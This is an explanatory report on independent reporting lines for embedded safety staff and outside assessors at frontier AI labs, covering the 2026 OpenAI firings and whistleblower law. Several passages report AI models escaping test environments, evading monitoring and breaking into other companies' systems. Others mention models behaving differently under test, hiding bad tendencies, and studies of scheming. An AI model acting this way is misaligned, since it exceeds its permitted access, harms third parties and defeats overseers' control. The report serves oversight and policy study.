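# Giving embedded safety staff in AI labs independent reporting lines

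## What a separate reporting line is and how leaders defeat it

An embedded overseer works inside an organisation to check it, but reports to someone other than its leaders. American regulators have long used such overseers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant, a federal bank regulator keeps a continuous presence inside banks with more than $500 billion in assets, and a slaughterhouse may not kill animals for human food unless a federal inspector is there. Each of these inspectors has a separate reporting line, a channel by which findings reach a board, regulator, court or government without passing through the local leaders, the people who run the plant, bank or company under inspection.

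In 2026 the idea reached frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised independent evaluators access comparable to an employee's. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in early December the White House said the labs would hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and that six companies set January dates for control standards and board reviews. It is harder to say whether evaluators and auditors can do their work in a lab whose leaders would rather they did not, and much of the answer depends on what "reporting line" means.

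### Why a lab would have overseers inside it

Most outside testing of AI models has consisted of sending requests through an interface before release and studying the answers. Charnock and colleagues argue that this misses risks that depend on how a lab uses its own models. Labs now have models write code, run experiments, and train and monitor other models. The danger depends on what permissions the models have, whether monitoring software covers what they do, and whether anyone acts on the alerts. Outside testers can see very little of this through an interface, and they may never get access to a model that the lab keeps for its own use.

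The timing of tests matters too. While OpenAI was training its o3 model, the rate at which the model mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be under test rose from 2% to over 20%. A model can also keep a bad tendency but stop showing visible signs of it by the end of training, so someone who tests only the finished version finds nothing.

Events in summer 2026 strengthened the argument. In July, models under internal test at OpenAI escaped their test environment, evaded monitoring and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The policy writer Anton Leicht concludes that oversight should focus on the company itself, since the decision that matters may be how someone sets up a training run, long before there is a product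 to test.

Labs have reasons to hesitate. People working on site overhear trade secrets, may learn embarrassing things that a court can later force them to disclose, and take up engineers' time. Charnock and colleagues judge that the benefits substantially outweigh these drawbacks. But most of the safeguards they recommend are terms in an agreement that the lab signs voluntarily, so a lab that wants no scrutiny can decline to sign, or sign and then obstruct the people on site.

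Internal safety staff are employees who find and report risks from the lab's models. They know the systems best but depend on the lab for everything. Most report only to a manager, and they become embedded overseers only if they can also report to the board or to someone outside the lab. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) propose one such arrangement in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. An audit team would report to the board and be separate from both the product and safety teams. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI encourages this by requiring signatories to make the board or an equivalent body responsible for assurance about how the company manages systemic risk. Gomez and colleagues concede that outsiders may still regard the result as the company "marking one's own homework".

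An outside organisation employs embedded assessors, who work inside the lab with access to its systems and staff. Evaluators from the nonprofit METR did this in short pilots at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. The lab still decides whether to have them back, as long as the arrangement is voluntary.

Government liaison staff are officials, or people answering to officials, who have standing access to a lab on a government's behalf. Leicht would give this access to third-party evaluators instead of officials, along with the telephone number of someone in government who can intervene. Leicht argues that American agencies lack the expertise and are fighting one another over who runs AI policy, and that Americans object to China placing political officials in the daily business of private firms. The evaluators would be employed by an outside assessor but would report to the government, as liaison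 staff do. They would also need a competent government contact, and the US government's small centre for assessing new AI systems has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

### Receiving the findings and controlling the career

Reporting to someone can mean sending them findings, or it can mean working under a person who decides your hiring, pay, performance ratings and dismissal. In most jobs, one manager fills both roles. Overseers often send their findings to one person while another controls their employment.

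Internal auditors, who check a company's controls for its board, call the two relations the "functional" line and the "administrative" line. Their professional body, the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), defines a functional line as one in which the board receives the head of audit's findings and also approves the audit plan, the budget, the head's pay, and any decision to appoint or remove the head. The IIA's advice on good practice leaves the chief executive only day-to-day administration. A company can easily send audit findings to the board, give it none of those approval powers, and still describe its auditors as reporting to the board. Chambers (2021), in *Are Boards Negligent When Internal Audit Heads Are Hired and Fired?*, warns that without a strong functional line, management can very easily limit the scope of the audit.

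When American prosecutors decide how to treat a company that has broken the law, they consider whether its compliance staff, the employees who are supposed to prevent lawbreaking, had any real power. The 2017 edition of the U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* included separate questions about whether compliance staff had a direct line to anyone on the board and who decided compliance officers' pay, bonuses, hiring and firing.

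A head of safety who reports to the board can still be under the chief executive's control, as an invented example shows. Suppose a lab's charter has the head of safety present a risk report to the board every quarter, but the chief executive sets the head's salary and bonus, approves the safety team's budget and can dismiss the head. In March the head reports that the monitoring software misses a tenth of what the lab's AI agents do, and that fixing it would delay a release by six weeks. The directors ask the chief executive about it, are told that engineers are handling it, and move on. At the end of the year the chief executive rates the head a poor collaborator, halves the bonus and gives a third of the safety team's computing budget to the product group. The board still receives the next report on time, but it is shorter because the team could run fewer tests, and milder because the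 head needs the income.

If the board controlled the safety head's pay and dismissal, the head could keep reporting bluntly, but would have less to report as long as the chief executive controlled the budget. Conversely, an assessor paid by an outside nonprofit doesn't have to worry about the lab's year-end ratings, but the contract may allow the assessor to share findings only with the lab.

### What an overseer must be able to do

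An embedded overseer needs to be able to see what is happening, report it, get a response, and keep their job. Professional auditors have arrived at much the same list. INTOSAI's *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2019), a set of eight principles that the world's national audit offices endorsed in 2007 and later reissued, covers all four abilities, as do the questions for prosecutors in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024).

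INTOSAI calls for auditors to have "timely, unfettered, direct, and free access" to documents and information. Prosecutors ask whether anything limits or delays compliance staff's access to data, and what the company is doing about it. For AI labs, Charnock and colleagues propose giving an assessor the same access as an employee who does similar risk assessments or a senior alignment researcher, plus anything else the assessor requests unless the lab gives a specific reason to refuse. Funding matters too, because a team that is too small can't read all the logs it has a right to see. INTOSAI says the executive should have no control over auditors' resources, and auditors should be able to appeal to the legislature when funds run short.

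Independence in reporting covers a report's content, timing and audience. Under the declaration, national auditors decide the content of their reports, and also the timing unless the law sets a schedule. Senior managers can weaken a reporting line just by sitting in on meetings with the directors, because a head of safety will speak differently with the chief executive in the room. Prosecutors therefore ask whether senior managers attend compliance staff's meetings with the directors, as well as how often those meetings happen.

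A response requires someone with the authority to act. Escalation means taking an unresolved concern to a higher or outside authority by an agreed procedure. Charnock and colleagues set out three steps for labs: a designated senior employee, then the board or a similar body, then a government agency. They see weaknesses at each step. The employee may have reasons to play down a finding, or too little standing to impose a costly remedy. The board must be independent and able to compel action. The prospect of a report to government may deter labs from volunteering. The strongest form of response is stop authority, the power to halt or delay an activity until someone resolves the concern. Meat inspectors have something close to this, since slaughter cannot lawfully continue without an inspector. Where companies have no such rule, prosecutors ask whether concerns from compliance staff ever led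 anyone to stop or change a deal.

An overseer's job security depends on removal protection, a rule that limits who may dismiss them and for what reasons. INTOSAI asks for long fixed terms, a removal process independent of the executive, and immunity from prosecution for acts in the normal course of duty. American antitrust prosecutors instead look at the outcome, asking whether compliance staff stay in place long enough to be effective, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs in Criminal Antitrust Investigations* (2024).

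These provisions are ideals, and INTOSAI acknowledges that no national audit office meets all of them. Such offices are also usually backed by a statute and a legislature, while a lab's head of safety has only an employment contract.

### How local leaders take those abilities away

Leaders who want less oversight seldom need to abolish it. Four tactics recur, and each does its first damage to a different ability.

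| Tactic | What happens | Ability it attacks first |
|---|---|---|
| Information cut-off | Leaders deny, delay or filter the documents, data, meetings or people an overseer needs | Seeing |
| Co-optation | The overseer comes to share or serve the leaders' interests | Saying |
| Sidelining | Leaders keep the overseer in post but out of the decisions that matter | Getting a response |
| Removal | Leaders dismiss the overseer, transfer him or her, or end the engagement | Keeping the post |

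Information cut-off is hard to prove because honest leaders also restrict access. Charnock and colleagues themselves recommend company-managed laptops, activity logs and physical separation from unrelated work to protect trade secrets and the models. A hostile manager can use the same measures to keep an assessor away from the server that matters. Their rule that a lab should explain each refusal cannot force the lab to be truthful, but it creates a record that a board or regulator can examine later.

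Sidelining an overseer often breaks no rule. The overseer keeps the title and continues to file reports, but leaders make the important decisions in meetings the overseer isn't invited to. American prosecutors call the result a "paper program". Sidelining then weakens the overseer's other abilities, because someone who is absent when decisions are made soon no longer knows what there is to object to.

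Co-optation can happen without any hostile act, because it grows out of the trust an overseer needs. Engineers explain how a system really works to people they trust. Leicht writes that if officials from the National Security Agency sat down with a lab's safety team, the team would "get up, grab their pizza, and leave". But familiarity also makes an overseer slower to accuse. The hope of a job or a further contract has the same effect, a bargain that economists model as collusion. These causes need different remedies. Rotation, the regular replacement of overseers, counters friendship, though each newcomer must learn the lab's systems afresh and at first sees less than the predecessor did. A cooling-off period counters the hope of a job. Certain senior American bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised.

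Removing a safety researcher silences that person and discourages those who stay from speaking up. Leaders can nearly always give another reason for the removal. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported on one such dispute from October 2026. OpenAI cited mishandled sensitive information, while one of the researchers said they were dismissed for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. A real breach of confidentiality can still serve as a pretext. Such a dispute is usually settled by whether someone other than the local leaders had to agree to the dismissal and saw the evidence first.

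### Which cases count as evidence

The AI cases are only months old, so most of the evidence must come from elsewhere. The comparisons relevant to a hostile lab are those where the overseer worked inside the organisation, had some channel past its leaders, and met resistance that left a record. Nuclear inspectors, bank examiners, inspectors general and data protection officers meet these conditions, as do the Boeing employees who certify aircraft for the regulator and the overseers whom legal orders placed at Apple and Twitter. The political officers of the Red Army and the Party committees in Chinese companies also meet them. Few people would want to copy their task, which was to secure obedience to a ruling party, but the commanders and managers they watched could use the same four tactics.

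The third condition skews the sample towards conflicts, which produce lawsuits, testimony and official inquiries. Successful oversight often leaves no such record, as when a plant manager repairs a fault the same afternoon an inspector points it out, or drops a bad idea because an inspector works down the corridor. A collection of documented conflicts will therefore make embedded oversight look worse than it is. It can show how an arrangement broke and which protection held, but not how often such arrangements fail. The sample also misses some failures. A co-opted overseer and contented leaders have no quarrel to record, so co-optation is probably more common than the documents suggest.

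The skew may be in the opposite direction among outside assessors at AI labs. Charnock and colleagues note that developers may be more willing to commission one-off reviews when they expect favourable findings. Both pilots took place at labs that had agreed to them, so they are weak evidence of how an unwilling lab would behave.

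## Safety staff employed by the labs and the OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

The dismissals of OpenAI's own employees are a better test of open conflict between a lab and its safety staff than the pilots the labs agreed to. On or just before 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said the three had mishandled sensitive information, and they replied that they had been doing their jobs. Outsiders still cannot tell who is right, and nobody independent of OpenAI's management is known to have examined the evidence before the three were fired.

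### Who safety staff answer to

At OpenAI, findings about a model's risks go to two bodies. The first is the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI staff. Under the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its models, this group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do, and the chief executive or a designee decides. The second is the Safety and Security Committee, which is made up of directors. They can demand information from management, and the board can reverse management's decision.

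The committee began with little independence. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) reported that chief executive Sam Altman would lead the committee, weeks after he dismantled the company's main safety team. By September 2024 Altman had left the committee and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, had become its chair.

The committee became more important in 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. In return, OpenAI made 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign over the restructuring, says the most important one requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. According to Longterm Wiki, the committee belongs to the nonprofit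 OpenAI Foundation, not the company, and has the authority to halt a model's release. The wiki's own fact-check found no explicit mention of this authority in the cited source, but Delaware's attorney general listed that power among the terms of the restructuring.

That gives OpenAI's committee real stop authority, at least on paper. But the committee has to learn of a problem before it can halt anything, and the managers whose decisions it reviews hire, pay and dismiss the safety researchers who are best placed to report one. In internal auditors' terms, the committee can receive findings but does not hold the rest of the functional reporting line.

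Anthropic relies more on a single officer. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards a model needs before the company trains it further or releases it, and the October 2024 version required a Responsible Scaling Officer to approve those decisions. Staff could report breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously, or to a director if the complaint was about the officer. The officer had to tell the board promptly about any breach that posed a material risk of catastrophe. Anthropic has since revised the policy. The officer it appointed in October 2024, Jared Kaplan, was a co-founder and the chief science officer. That gave him more standing than most heads of compliance have in their companies, but it also meant that the officer was one of the company's leaders.

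Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is further from daily work. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and its founding design gave them the power to choose a majority of the directors over time. A large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trustees could vote to replace directors who ignored safety, but this would be slow and would do little for a researcher whose manager has just cut off their access to the models.

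### Earlier safety teams at OpenAI

In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team, its best-known safety team, to work out how to control AI systems more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led it. OpenAI publicly pledged the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said afterwards that OpenAI had given the team too few resources and had not honoured the pledge. The team had no director, regulator or contract to enforce the pledge, so it could complain about the missing computing power but could not make OpenAI supply it.

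A month earlier OpenAI had fired two researchers who had worked on safety, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* relays a report that the company accused them of leaking confidential information. Aschenbrenner later gave a different account in a podcast interview. He said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies and had shared it with board members. He said that management was displeased and that the company cited the memo when it fired him. He also said the alleged leak was a safety planning document that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing anything sensitive. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, warned that this was only Aschenbrenner's side but noted that OpenAI had not responded in more than a week.

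If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, he was fired for using the kind of channel that a separate reporting line is supposed to provide. Directors could read his memo, but evidently they either lacked the power to keep him or chose not to use it.

OpenAI could also make it expensive for people to speak out after they left. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by Willison, found that departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company and never to acknowledge that the promise existed. Those who refused could lose all the equity they had already earned, probably worth millions of dollars. OpenAI dropped the terms in May 2024, after Piper exposed them. Until then, a safety researcher who resigned in protest could lose most of several years' pay by explaining why.

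In early 2026 OpenAI also disbanded its mission alignment team, which it had created in September 2024 to promote the company's mission, and reassigned the team's seven employees, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". Companies often reorganise, and nothing in the report suggests that this was punishment. But even if it had been, a rule that protected staff only against dismissal would not have applied.

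### What happened to Korbak, Balesni and Wang

The dismissals followed the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that 20 House Democrats sent to OpenAI. Citing *The New York Times*, the lawmakers wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If this account is right, the warning reached people who could act on it through the internal channel, and they put the schedule first. The lawmakers added that OpenAI's 31 August reply to an earlier letter left out the warnings.

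After the breach, OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) identifies Wang as a programme manager on the safety team. All three had posted on X in September, either calling on labs to slow down or raising safety concerns.

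*The Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI said at the time that the three researchers had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". The researchers gave their own accounts a week later.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him. A security guard took his badge and walked him out. OpenAI told him orally, but not in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.

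Wang said OpenAI told her it was firing her for opening an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access to the mailbox for recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department did not. She said she then opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes.

Balesni was working across companies on monitorability, which is how well people can follow what a model is doing and why, often by reading its written reasoning. The three wrote that board members and executives supported this work, that he kept his managers informed throughout, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni blamed the dismissals on the company's near-term interests. Even if directors did support his work, that did not stop management from dismissing him.

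The researchers published a joint letter on 8 October. It was addressed to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, according to *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), an article on the news site Bot Mutiny that drew on TechCrunch's reporting. The researchers denied leaking to *The Information*, which had reported in September that OpenAI's new Astra model was harder to monitor. They also denied dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They asked OpenAI to keep its models monitorable, to carry out its promise to place outside auditors inside the company, and to let safety staff keep talking openly with outside experts. They feared that OpenAI might use their dismissals to justify ending METR's work or narrowing its access.

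OpenAI responded the next day that an investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" going beyond what the three had disclosed. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied retaliating and said it had never dismissed anyone for speaking up about risks. The company also said it was completing contracts with outside assessors and praised the researchers' work. In an internal memo, a research leader agreed with their recommendations. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the "pattern of misconduct" went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group, but did not directly answer when asked which policies the three had broken.

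According to reports later in October, OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research. An employer could reasonably find this suspicious, since the setting destroys the record of what someone shared. But many people who work on security use it by habit, and METR and Redwood had both had authorised access to OpenAI after the breach. The missing messages might have shown whether the researchers had done anything wrong.

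### What is settled and what is in dispute

Both sides agree that OpenAI fired the three and cited the handling of information as its reason, and neither disputes that Korbak was supposed to talk to METR. They disagree about whether any of the three gave confidential material to outsiders without permission, and about why OpenAI acted. OpenAI has not identified the information, so nobody outside the company can compare it with the policies. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cites a Bloomberg report that some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

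A lab can have honest reasons to guard technical details that also matter to safety. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI about design changes in Astra, including "opaque recurrence", and how the company had assessed their effect on oversight of its agents. With opaque recurrence, a model does more of its reasoning internally instead of writing it out. Competitors would like to know how that works, but so would anyone judging whether a monitor can still catch a misbehaving model. An employee who discusses the design with an outside evaluator may therefore be both leaking a trade secret and reporting a safety problem.

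For this reason, a finding that the researchers broke a confidentiality rule would not settle whether OpenAI retaliated. Investigators would also need to know whether OpenAI had dismissed other employees for similar breaches, who started the investigation, and when. The House Democrats asked some of this in their letter of 29 October, which Constantin reports contained 11 sets of questions with a deadline of 13 November. They asked what the three researchers had shared and with whom, why it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Individual members of Congress cannot compel a company to hand over its investigation file, though a letter like this can embarrass it.

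No board review of the dismissals or lawsuit over them appears to have become public. Two official inquiries into other matters at OpenAI began at about the same time. California's attorney general issued a subpoena as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks from the company's models, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. These inquiries could turn up relevant documents, but their purpose is not to decide whether the three should have kept their jobs.

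The effect on colleagues is also hard to measure. The researchers wrote that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and Wang told those who remained that they "could be next, without being told why". The three are well placed to know but have an interest in being believed, and frightened employees rarely come forward to confirm such claims. The lack of a clear public explanation probably also does harm. Cautious employees who have to guess which act was forbidden will avoid outside evaluators altogether, whereas they could avoid just that act if OpenAI told them exactly what it was.

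### What whistleblower law would have covered

American whistleblower law usually protects people who report certain kinds of wrongdoing to certain recipients. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, pointed out soon after the firings that California law protects employees who inform the government, law enforcement or their own company, but not those who inform private outsiders or the press. He knew of no law covering disclosure to an outside safety group, and thought there probably should not be one. He reserved judgement on whether the firings were right.

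California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, adds protections for employees of frontier AI developers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

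Congress has also considered a federal law, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which was still a proposal when Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) analysed it in July in a paper of the same name. The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law or a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, health or national security. They could report to a regulator, the US Attorney General, Congress or a superior. The table applies both texts to acts like those in the OpenAI dispute.

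| Act | Does SB 53 protect it? | Would the federal bill protect it? |
|---|---|---|
| An employee warns executives that monitoring of new models is inadequate | Yes, if the danger reaches the catastrophic threshold or the company is breaking the Act | Yes, if the danger is substantial and the company failed to respond appropriately |
| An employee gives details of an incident to METR | No | No |
| An employee posts concerns on X | No | No |
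| An employee tells California's attorney general that the lab is violating SB 53 | Yes | No, because the bill covers only violations of federal law |
| A METR evaluator reports a lab's misconduct to a federal agency | No, because the evaluator is not the lab's employee | Probably not, for the same reason |

On the known facts, neither law would clearly have protected any of the three. Korbak says OpenAI fired him over conversations with METR, and neither law covers disclosures to METR. Wang says the stated reason was an email she opened, which is not a disclosure. To win under either law, she would have to show that she had earlier raised a protected concern and that it contributed to her dismissal. Balesni perhaps has the best argument, because he kept his managers informed. But he would still need to show that he told them about a danger or violation of a kind the law covers, and that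 OpenAI fired him partly for telling them and not only for what he sent outside the company.

SB 53 and the federal bill would both help an employee who got that far. If the employee proves that a protected report was a contributing factor in the dismissal, both shift the burden of proof to the employer. SB 53 then requires the company to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. OpenAI would have to produce the investigation in court and explain how it had treated comparable breaches. The federal bill would add reinstatement and double back pay with interest, and would stop an employer from forcing the case into private arbitration.

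Gitau and colleagues support the bill but find several gaps that matter in a lab. One is the phrase about a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, which they call unprecedented in federal whistleblower law and would delete. The employees who reportedly warned OpenAI about monitoring would have to prove both that the danger was substantial and that the response was inadequate, and the bill does not define an adequate response. OpenAI could point to the monitors it has built since, which in a replay flagged the Hugging Face breach more than 30 hours in advance.

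They would also have courts presume retaliation when an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of a protected report, unless the employer can show otherwise. The OpenAI dismissals came within 90 days of the July breach becoming public, so such a presumption could have mattered a great deal if the researchers made a protected report in that period. Pay and visas need attention as well. Much of a senior researcher's pay is unvested equity, and the courts have not settled whether back pay includes it. A foreign researcher who loses the job may also lose the right to stay in the country and have to leave within weeks, which compensation several years later does little to remedy.

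Gitau and colleagues would also protect public disclosure as a last resort, where other channels have failed or would be futile, or where the danger is serious and imminent. This goes further than Bullock thinks wise, and Bullock's caution is partly justified. An outside safety group has no legal duty to guard what it learns, and a right to hand it any document would make labs less willing to let their staff talk to outsiders. A last-resort rule avoids much of this problem, since an employee would first have to try a regulator or the company. It is not clear that the rule would have helped Korbak, who describes his conversations with METR as ordinary work, not a last resort.

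SB 53 also has a provision that applies before anyone is fired. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel for safety disclosures, give the person who made a disclosure monthly updates on any investigation, and share disclosures and responses with officers and directors at least quarterly. If a disclosure accuses an officer or director, the company must leave that person out. The statute requires a separate reporting line, but a limited one, because the company still runs the channel and investigates the complaints. Anonymity is also weak protection in a small team, where a manager may recognise the author from the technical details.

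### When raising concerns is the job

Safety staff face a further problem that most whistleblowers do not, because raising concerns is part of their job. Lawyers call such reports duty speech, and some American courts have treated them as ordinary work that whistleblower protections don't cover. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), a prosecutor said his superiors had punished him for a memo criticising a search warrant. The Supreme Court held that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. That ruling does not govern private companies, but some federal courts have applied a similar "manager rule" to private employees in wage cases. Under that rule, the law against retaliation protects a personnel manager who tells the company it is underpaying people only if the manager has stepped outside the normal role.

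In an AI lab, the manager rule would give an accountant who stumbled on a dangerous model more protection than a researcher paid to look for one. Congress addressed this problem for federal employees in 2012 by extending protection to disclosures made in the normal course of their duties, but those whose main job is to investigate wrongdoing must also show that the employer acted in reprisal. California's general whistleblower statute covers a disclosure whether or not making it is part of the employee's job. SB 53 defines the protected group as people responsible for safety risks, so a court that excluded disclosures made as part of the job would leave that group with very little protection. If the federal AI bill passed without a clause covering such disclosures, a lab's lawyers could still try to invoke the manager rule.

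Even with a clear clause, it would be hard to prove why a lab dismissed a safety researcher. A researcher may write several risk memos a month, most of them routine, so almost any dismissal will closely follow one. If every memo counted equally, a lab could hardly dismiss a bad researcher without a lawsuit. But if the researcher had to show that a particular memo caused the dismissal, a manager could wait until the two no longer seemed connected.

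The OpenAI researchers are in an even more awkward position, because a whistleblower claim would be difficult whether or not their defence is true. They say they acted within their jobs: Korbak was supposed to talk to METR, the company gave Wang access to the mailbox, and Balesni had his managers' support. If that is true, OpenAI fired them for authorised work, which may be unfair but is not in itself retaliation against a whistleblower. Unfairness alone is seldom enough for a claim, because most private employees in California can be dismissed without cause. If it is false, and they went outside their jobs to warn METR or Redwood, the whistleblower statutes do not cover disclosures to those organisations.

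## Outside assessors working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI could dismiss Korbak, Balesni and Wang because it employed them. It cannot dismiss outside assessors, but it can negotiate which systems they see, whom they may question and what they may publish. Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated these terms several times in 2026, and by December OpenAI was arguing about them in public with one of its assessors.

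### The first visits

Outside testers started from a weak position. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) contains extracts from the contracts that testers signed at the time. The contracts let testers use their results for research only if OpenAI first approved the text in writing. Whatever testers learned from an unreleased model was confidential. The contract terms were also confidential, so testers who found them too strict were not free to describe them. OpenAI offered to pay every tester, though some declined, and said payment never depended on the results.

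For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR prepared a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report itself.

In March one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems, and report that it uncovered several weaknesses Anthropic had not known about. That is a good result for three weeks of one person's work, and a larger team might have found more, since METR examined only part of the monitoring.

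The next engagement began after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. METR and Redwood Research investigated on site for six days, over three visits in July and August. They received more than a thousand logs of what the agents had done, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), which summarises reporting by Reuters. But they could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they gave a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which Charnock and colleagues describe as often unreliable.

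OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after the company commented on it. They wrote that they had left out nothing that mattered to their conclusions apart from the exclusions they identified, and they praised the access OpenAI had given them. There is no sign that OpenAI suppressed a conclusion. Still, readers can allow for a redaction if the investigators disclose it, but a change of emphasis is harder to judge because nobody outside can see the original wording.

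### The September pledges and the bargaining afterwards

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He proposed a permanent arrangement in which evaluators would have access similar to employees' and could publish their findings on risks, incidents and internal practices without editorial interference. On 12 September Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access".

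These promises left most of the details open. Six days after Altman's pledge, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations tried to supply them in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Their open letter sets five conditions:

- **Independence.** A lab should not own or govern the evaluating organisation or have other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on the findings.
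- **Several viewpoints.** Each lab should admit more than one organisation, and evaluators should be free to publicise their disagreements with one another and with the lab's employees.
- **Transparency.** Evaluators should be able to describe their methods, findings, access and terms, and to speak promptly and without a filter to the board. Redactions should have a time limit and protect only intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
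- **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators need safeguards against vengeful lawsuits, and funding that will continue after an unflattering report.
- **Access.** Evaluators should see what the lab's own highly privileged employees see, and talk to relevant staff one to one.

OpenAI published its own plan on 22 September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes four areas for review and seven principles. Much of the plan concerns safety cases, which are structured arguments that a company is adequately managing the risks of an activity, such as training a model or using it internally. Each safety case consists of specific claims that evidence can test. Assessors would ask whether the evidence is sound, whether the team kept to the conditions in the safety case, and whether the training methods reward deception. OpenAI wanted labs to have time to fix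 problems before publication and the right to request redactions.

Safety cases give assessors specific claims to check, but the company writes those claims. An assessor who tests only them can miss a danger the company never thought to make a claim about. Charnock and colleagues want assessors to have enough freedom to look for such "unknown unknowns".

Meanwhile, the labs were negotiating over who would control the reports. According to Radar Digital, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial restrictions. OpenAI denied wanting approval over whole reports, saying its practice was to remove confidential information and let assessors tell readers about any substantial changes. Anthropic said its existing evaluators controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but acknowledged that it reserved the right to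 approve reports from organisations it had not worked with before.

Anthropic's rule is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise. A lab has good reason to be careful with people it doesn't know, but it could redact its secrets without having a say over the rest of the report. The rule may also encourage new evaluators to keep their first reports mild, because they get editorial control only once they have an established relationship with the lab.

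The negotiators also discussed having employees monitor the assessors' work, and stopping members of one team from working at competing labs at the same time. Both would help protect trade secrets. But engineers would probably speak less frankly to an assessor while someone from the company is listening.

### What OpenAI agreed to in November

On 16 November OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations. Each has a separate subject.

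Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo studies whether models scheme (covertly work against their developers). The team is to assess four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert control, that strong tests do not bring out attempts to do so, that models have not made such attempts during internal use, and that the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable. OpenAI said that for the first stage it would provide selected released and unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data, monitoring records, and researchers who could explain them. Apollo plans two public reports.

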